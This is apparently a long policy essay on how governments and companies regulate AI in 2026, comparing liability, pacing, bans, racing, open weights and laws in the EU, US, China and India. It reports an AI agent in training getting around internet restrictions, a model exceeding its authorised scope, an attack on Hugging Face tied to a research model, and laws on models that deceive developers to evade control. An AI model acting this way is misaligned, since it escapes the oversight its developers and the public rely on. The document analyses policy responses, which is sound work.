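After the 2026 incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan called for laws that make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do. If a badly isolated test has a 2 percent chance of causing $50 million of damage to others, the expected damage is $1 million, so a company liable for it has a financial reason to spend up to that much on preventing it.

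But liability has limits. Victims may be unable to prove which system caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. Kapoor and Narayanan would add standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as an important way to pace the industry.

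Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as normal technology, expect it to spread slowly, so they want governments to speed up its useful applications. In 2000 an American law gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online business. Clear rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. To help AI spread, a government could digitise its records, train workers and improve the electricity grid. They warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because insurers might use AI for tasks as different as reading a scanned form and rejecting a claim.

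They would also strengthen social safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. The normal-technology forecast implies that governments have time to do this, but it doesn't settle whether winners should compensate losers, which is a question of fairness.

### Slowing AI down

People who fear an autonomous power want to act before it exists, because they don't expect a second chance. Their mildest proposal resembles the way governments regulate aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism.

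Regulators like computing power as a threshold because they can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold of 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

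But developers need less and less computing power to reach the same ability. If efficiency triples each year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a developer could match that model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 0.7 × 10²⁵ after two, which is under the threshold. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold and would end up supervising many more developers, including some universities.

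Testing before release would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still evaluating its models. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited that attack and the growing role of AI in AI research as his reasons for wanting to slow down. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
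- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His objection is a good reason to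 make evaluators compulsory and have someone other than the companies choose them, but a weaker reason to oppose having evaluators.

The other two steps address what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses customers, while its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. Each company therefore keeps going, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. An agreement could solve this, but only if each company can check that the others comply, so embedded evaluators matter for the later steps too.

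In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies made a more modest request. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. According to Willison, the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories' reason, quoted in Fortune (2026), is that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly could sign such a letter, since the tools cost little and nobody has to use them.

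*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a safety test finds dangerous capabilities in a model, its developer should stop the relevant work and tell the other developers, who would stop similar work. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. The scheme restricts nobody until a test finds a dangerous capability, but it works only if the tests catch the danger in time.

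On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out his ideas as five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit on self-improvement, and meet stricter safety standards as their models became more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that authorities could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. These powers go well beyond the June proposal and would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

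Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Researchers would use the time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

In the simple model of recursive self-improvement, ten doublings of efficiency at r = 2 take about 5.8 years instead of 3.3 if each doubling requires a new AI model and all capability research stops during each 90-day wait. More importantly, no doubling can take less than 90 days, so progress can't accelerate without limit. In practice the wait would slow research less, because a company could keep doing research with its previous model, which may be nearly as good.

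If AI would save lives, some people will die because it was delayed. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If a year's delay in AI meant that 5 percent of them died who would otherwise have lived, that would be 3 million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. But the autonomous-power view can't settle whether that trade is acceptable, and someone who agrees with all these numbers could still oppose the delay because they refuse to sacrifice people who will certainly die for a speculative reduction in risk.

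### Banning superintelligence

Some people think any pace is too fast. The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people have signed the letter. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has called for an international treaty with the same aim.

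A treaty would need a definition that inspectors could apply. They can't test a superintelligence before it exists, so governments would have to ban steps towards it, such as training runs above a certain size or AI research without human supervision. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. But as training became more efficient, they would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

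The essay in Persuasion replies to Miotti that the same AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it. This is a reasonable objection to banning medical AI, but a weaker one to banning superintelligence, unless designing the vaccine requires it.

Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, wants its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, because the answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China. If they mainly disagree about whether companies can build superintelligence safely, a perfect treaty would not change Amodei's mind.

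OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's principles, suggests another approach. OpenAI's leaders want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Any such limit would depend heavily on whether the people in the comparison can use AI themselves. A system far ahead of an unaided person may be only slightly ahead of a person who uses AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan prefer the second comparison.

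### Racing ahead

Supporters of the dominance doctrine want their own country to build superintelligence first, and favour fewer rules at home and tighter export controls. For instance, a company might need a government licence to sell advanced chips abroad, so that rival countries would have less computing power for training AI models.

Politicians can support an AI race without believing in superintelligence, since they may want economic growth or a stronger army. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Trump also warned that new rules would drive American firms into oblivion while China raced ahead, according to an op-ed in the Hindustan Times.

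Amodei also supports export controls, but he would use some of the resulting lead for safety, whereas a racer would use it to stay in front. A country with a six-month lead can slow down for up to six months without falling behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a better one.

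The Internet Governance Project (2026) finds it incoherent to ask China to cooperate while denying it chips. Rivals did something similar in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles while Western countries still restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union already had its missiles, and China may be less willing to accept a limit that would keep it permanently behind. Alberto reports that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

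The dominance doctrine requires the largest value judgment of all these programmes. Its supporters must believe that their own government deserves power over everyone else and would use it well.

### Does restriction make the world safer?

Licensing, chip controls and bans on open models are forms of non-proliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan think this approach makes society brittle. It relies on keeping powerful AI in a few hands, and it fails if somebody steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one. A society that had depended on the restriction would then have no other defence.

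Concentration also creates technical weaknesses. If thousands of hospitals and banks use the same AI model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it at all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only employees of a few companies could study the most capable models closely enough to do some kinds of safety research. Those companies would also gain more economic and political power, a danger that people on all three sides already rank highly.

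In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone, Americans included. The ban lasted 18 days. A single order to one company had cut off all its customers from both models, including any who were using them to defend themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about how far restrictions would have to go. Nuclear non-proliferation was somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. They argue that to keep powerful AI scarce, governments would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. The US government once restricted encryption software because it could help criminals hide,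 and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

People who fear autonomous AI reply, with good reason, that resilience depends on being able to recover. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but deaths from an engineered virus are permanent, and extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Encryption is a poor precedent for technologies that might kill millions. AI also has at least one physical bottleneck, since training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips that very few factories can make.

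A restriction that delays harm by six months can be very useful if the harm is recoverable, because defenders can use the time to prepare. If the harm is extinction, the delay only postpones it unless people use the time to make the technology safe. Anyone who believes superintelligence would be fatal and alignment won't be ready in time therefore needs a restriction that holds indefinitely, which is the hardest kind to enforce.

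Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case on cyberattacks, because weak defences are a problem whoever attacks. Their case is weaker on biological weapons. They want to control materials and equipment, but a single failure of those controls could be catastrophic, so extra safeguards on the AI model would be valuable even if people sometimes got around them. On loss of control, the two sides disagree about whether AI that could escape human control is possible. If it is, making powerful AI widely available would be extremely dangerous; otherwise, restricting AI would concentrate power for no good reason.

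Resilience is also hard to build because it requires legislators, hospitals, software firms and dozens of agencies to act together, whereas a president can restrict one company by signing an order. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that American governments have so far done little to build resilience, so rejecting a flawed restriction may in practice mean having no protection at all.

### How long could a restriction last?

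Open-weight models limit what a developer can achieve by withholding a closed model. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall them. AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which suggests that withholding a particular hacking ability keeps it scarce for about that long. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that the gap was at most a few months.

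A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models could complete hacking tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones could (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8). A bank attacked by criminals using open models would therefore face noticeably weaker tools than the best closed models.

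The lag isn't fixed either. The Internet Governance Project reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately accused Chinese firms of catching up by distilling American models. If the accusation is true, preventing distillation would lengthen the lag, though both American companies have a commercial interest in making it. A cheaper training method would shorten the lag whatever governments did, and a slowdown would shorten it too. If closed developers stopped for six months while open ones continued, most or all of the lag would disappear. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" even among American companies, because they are rarely more than a few months apart.

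Downloading a model is also easier than running it. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 744 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes, more than twenty times the memory of a top gaming card. That requirement would keep many teenagers from running the model, but not a criminal gang that can rent servers.

### Should a developer release a model that is good at hacking?

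Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that can take over a poorly defended corporate network, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests. If it published them, users could remove the model's safeguards by training it further, and the company could not see how they used it. But hospitals could run the model on their own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and independent researchers could examine it.

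| Programme | What it asks first | Likely decision | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law (mirage view) | Has anyone outside the company confirmed what the model can do? | Allow release and hold the company to its claims | Evidence of illegal data use or of harm to particular people |
| Resilience (normal-technology view) | What could attackers do with it that they can't do already? | Give defenders early access, then release it | Signs that attackers would gain more than defenders |
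| Restriction (autonomous-power view) | Could anyone stop it if something went wrong? | Keep the weights secret | Strong evidence that it stays harmless even after further training |
| Racing (dominance doctrine) | Would it help our side more than our rivals? | Disputed | Whether foreign users would otherwise choose a rival's model |

Critics on the mirage side may suspect that a company calls its model too dangerous to release to make it sound impressive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, over fears of misuse. It released that version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This suspicion is harder to justify when a government institute has run its own tests on the model. Existing law would let the police prosecute anyone who used the model to hack into a hospital, but it might not reach an attacker in another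 country or compensate the patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan would look at how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders use the same tools and often know their own systems better than an attacker. In 2025 they were therefore confident that better tools would favour defenders. By September 2026 they thought AI agents might plausibly upset that balance, which strengthens the case for giving defenders a head start.

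How much a head start helps depends on how quickly defenders fix their systems. Suppose the company waits six months before releasing the model, and each month 10 percent of the hospitals that are still vulnerable fix their systems. About 53 percent remain vulnerable at release (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If only 2 percent fix them each month, 89 percent remain vulnerable. A government that restricts a model but doesn't pay for repairs therefore wastes most of the delay.

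Someone who fears loss of control would refuse to release the model even after six months, because a copy that misbehaved could keep running on computers its developer can't reach. But refusing achieves little if another company publishes a similar model soon afterwards, so that person also has to decide whether to support a law against all such releases. Refusing to release a model doesn't commit someone to supporting a ban. Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

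People who want their own country to win disagree about open models. Some would never give a hacking tool to a rival. Others think that if American companies keep their models closed, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made a similar argument in an open letter that more than 100 companies signed. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it would benefit if companies followed his advice.

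Even with perfect evidence about the model, the company would have to choose whom to leave at risk. If it publishes the weights, a small hospital that can't update its systems is more exposed to attack. If it keeps them secret, a volunteer who maintains widely used software may be unable to afford the tool that would find the flaws before attackers do. The company can estimate how many people are in each position, but it still has to decide whether it is worse to put the hospital at risk or to leave the volunteer without help.

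## Which view do current laws and policies reflect?

Legislators rarely write a forecast of AI into law, but many of their rules make sense only if a particular forecast is right. Rules for software that ranks job applicants are based on the view that AI is a product that may harm the people it is used to assess. Rules that apply once a company has trained a large enough model, before anyone has found a use for it, are based on the view that the model itself could be dangerous. The EU has both kinds of rules, and so do the American states collectively.

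### Europe regulates uses and models separately

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act's high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Companies that sell AI for these uses will have to check their training data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it. Article 14 also requires a design that helps supervisors stay aware of "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. Requiring that a person can stop the system fits the normal-technology view that people can keep control. The automation bias rule addresses misplaced trust, a central worry of critics on the mirage side.

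An employer can't avoid the rules just by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission, in its draft guidance, looks at how much the software influences the decision.

One of the Act's bans comes even closer to the mirage view. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The lawmakers justify this ban in the Act's recitals by citing serious concerns about whether such systems have a scientific basis.

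The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, partly reflect the autonomous-power view. Every provider must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The recitals mention models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems with keeping a model aligned with what people intend, all of which are fears from the autonomous-power view. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm that spreads because so many people and businesses use the same model, which is a normal-technology concern.

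| Rules | When they apply | Highest fine (whichever is larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Since 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
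| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The highest fines are for practices that harm particular people today, while a company that neglects loss of control risks a fine less than half as large. But the Commission can now evaluate frontier models and restrict access to them, as well as fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

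The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays protection for job applicants from biased ranking tools until December 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up authorities, although the delay could look like a decision that frontier models matter more than faulty hiring software, since the Commission can already investigate OpenAI. Even after December 2027, the rules won't apply to a tool already on the market until its maker significantly changes its design, according to Legal 500.

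The same amendment added the two bans that took effect in December. A company breaks the bans if it sells a tool for making such images, or if users can foreseeably make the images with its software and it lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a provider is unlikely to meet this test with contract terms alone. The bans hold companies responsible for what their software foreseeably does, as Rehak would want.

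Enforcement has so far focused on model providers. The EU's AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, and the AI Office was tracking how far companies had automated AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A regulator who was sure that AI is a mirage would have little reason to track this automation.

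The Act applies to companies anywhere that sell AI in the EU, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Safety researchers would most want the law to cover this stage, but the lawmakers evidently expected the danger to begin when a model is sold. Because of the exemption, it is unclear whether the Act covered the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

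### American states and the catastrophic risks

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so states have written their own. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both focus on large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the developer of a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under these two laws.

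California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that they use only internally. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the causes. The autonomous-power view is therefore part of state law, but in a mild form. California can fine a company for hiding its safety plans but can't stop it from training or releasing a model. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

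Later measures rely more on outside checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois, whose frontier law is SB 315, now requires safety audits, and that new California laws set up a process for validating AI auditors. Auditors make sense under any of the three views. A skeptic would want them to check whether the company's claims are true, while someone who fears autonomous AI would want them to look for signs that the model is deceiving its developer.

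Incident reporting has equally broad support. Critics on the mirage side get a public record of failures that companies would prefer to hide, Kapoor and Narayanan get data on which defences need work, and people who fear loss of control get an early warning. But the legal definitions of an incident suit some views better than others. In the EU, a serious incident includes a breach of fundamental rights, so something like the Dutch benefits scandal could qualify. California's definition concentrates on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would not cover such a case.

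California's definition might also miss the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. The law is meant to give early warning of loss of control, but it may not require a report of this attack, which is the clearest warning so far.

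States have had more trouble regulating everyday uses of AI. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law the same year.

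Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state laws, and the argument depends partly on how fast AI will change. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year federal freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of hacking task that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, which is AISI's figure, it would grow about 200-fold in three years (2^(36/4.7) ≈ 202). Someone who expects AI to change society over decades would consider three years a short wait.

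### Washington rejects the warnings but keeps the safeguards voluntary

In September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* (2026) reports. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Launches Jaw-Dropping AI Conspiracy Theory Self-Own*.

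These remarks sound like the mirage view, but Trump's position is closest to the dominance doctrine. He expects AI to be enormously capable and to pose little danger, and he wants America to have it first. Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, he ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His preference for existing law does resemble the mirage view's programme. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices under laws that long predate AI.

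His administration has been less consistent than his posts. In June, Executive Order 14409 asked companies to give the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order explicitly did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the Internet Governance Project argues that the order had ruled out exactly this.

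On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The companies promised four things:

- controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
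- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump therefore signed a document about models that act against their makers' intentions, fifteen days after mocking people who worry about such models taking over. The two positions are compatible if he sees such models as a security fault that companies can fix, much as Kapoor and Narayanan do, though they would want stronger enforcement. The accord has no penalties, no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

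The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are set.

Congress may soon want more than this. In November Democrats won majorities in both houses, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres heavily influenced their vote. The original version of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to allow stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits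 for recursive self-improvement. Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill.

### China and India

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the date approached. In a draft from December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had proposed that chatbots with human personalities remind users they are talking to a machine. Providers would also have to watch for emotional dependence, and a person would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Weizenbaum saw a similar attachment in people who used ELIZA, and critics on the mirage side could support all these measures. But the draft also called for training data that reflects "core socialist values", which has more to do with the state's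 control of speech than with any forecast of AI.

China has also agreed to discuss larger dangers. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement to talk does not commit either country to slowing AI development. But the channel could help one government persuade the other that a cyberattack came from a runaway agent or a criminal gang, so it is useful even to governments that disagree about superintelligence.

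India's approach is closest to the normal-technology view. Its guidelines of November 2025 set out principles such as accountability and safety, and rely mostly on existing laws and each industry's regulators. *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) reports that the government sees no reason to slow its AI efforts. India mainly uses models built abroad, so strict rules for developers would currently apply to few Indian companies.

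Shinde's interviews suggest that people in the industry disagree about whether this is enough. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works on AI testing, wants an independent regulator that can delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs an AI company, would make rules binding for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance but keep them voluntary for models until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale. He thinks India most urgently needs people and laboratories that can test the models its banks and ministries are already buying.

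The declaration from India's international AI summit in February 2026 also favours "industry-led voluntary measures". MeriTalk contrasts this with the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which focused on safety, and notes that the new wording matches the Trump administration's position. Nearly 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, compared with 28 for Bletchley. The larger number is weak evidence that governments agree about AI, since they can sign a text that commits them to little, whatever they expect from AI.

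### What companies did under their own rules

In February 2026 Anthropic removed an unusual pledge from its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

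A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals could make this change while still fearing AI as much as before. A company that only wants to keep selling could make it too, so outsiders can learn little from it about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work after the incidents of 2026. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reward-based training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it said it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

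OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

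Most of these decisions look like an airline grounding a faulty plane, finding the fault and flying it again. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. That fits Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on control better than the belief that nobody can make such systems safe. The shelved release is better evidence of concern about alignment, because the problem was the model's own behaviour. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI could have withheld it for that reason alone.

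The pauses are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that voluntary rules are enough, because the companies themselves decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to resume. Companies that agree on a pause with rivals also risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed some over alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

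### Beliefs or interests?

Perhaps beliefs about AI's future have little influence on current laws and policies. Governments want economic growth and military strength, companies want light and predictable rules, and both can find a forecast to justify what they already want.

The EU's AI Act provides some of the best evidence for this explanation because it exempts all military, defence and national security uses. A law written mainly out of fear of autonomous AI would be unlikely to exempt weapons. National governments wanted to keep control of their own security, which explains the exemption better than any of the three views does.

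American chip policy is equally hard to trace to any one view of where AI is heading. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Someone who feared superintelligence would oppose the sales, and so would most people who want to keep China behind. A supporter of the race could argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but that argument also suits Nvidia, which profits from them.

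Official strategies often describe AI as an industry that countries compete to lead. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* calls the American plan a "full-stack industrial and diplomatic strategy". In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, governments call AI a transformative force for long-term prosperity and commit to reliable supply chains.

Companies have also had close access to the people who write the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, and Sam Altman met congressional leaders the same week (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August the White House discussed rules for frontier models with the leading companies and kept those rules private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's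 AI law, and the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled.

Business interests may also explain why rules for everyday uses have run into delays in both Europe and Colorado while rules for frontier models have gone ahead. Frontier rules require some paperwork from a handful of very rich companies, whereas rules on hiring or lending software affect thousands of ordinary businesses, which can all complain to their representatives. This explanation is simpler than that of critics who blame talk of extinction for the neglect of present harms.

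Members of the Trump administration suspect the AI companies of similar motives. Vice President JD Vance said their requests for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reports. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Critics on the mirage side make much the same accusation but conclude that governments should regulate these companies more strictly.

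But industry has lost some important fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed his state's law although a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure is a forecast that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster AI would spread.

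New evidence has also changed policy when officials' interests stayed the same. In March 2026 the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Then Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find flaws in widely used software, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives (Fortune, 2026). By June the White House was asking to see new models before release. Officials had wanted to protect American banks and networks all along, but they had learned more about what AI could do. This is good evidence that beliefs about capability affect policy, but little evidence about whether anyone in the White House fears losing control of AI.

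Interests explain who escapes a rule and how weakly governments enforce it better than they explain what the rule is about. Lobbying may well be why the White House accord has no penalties, but its promise to stop models from hacking other systems is hard to explain without the incidents of that summer. Elections also give politicians an interest in acting on voters' beliefs. A member of Congress who thinks superintelligence is science fiction may still vote to audit recursive self-improvement if enough voters fear it.

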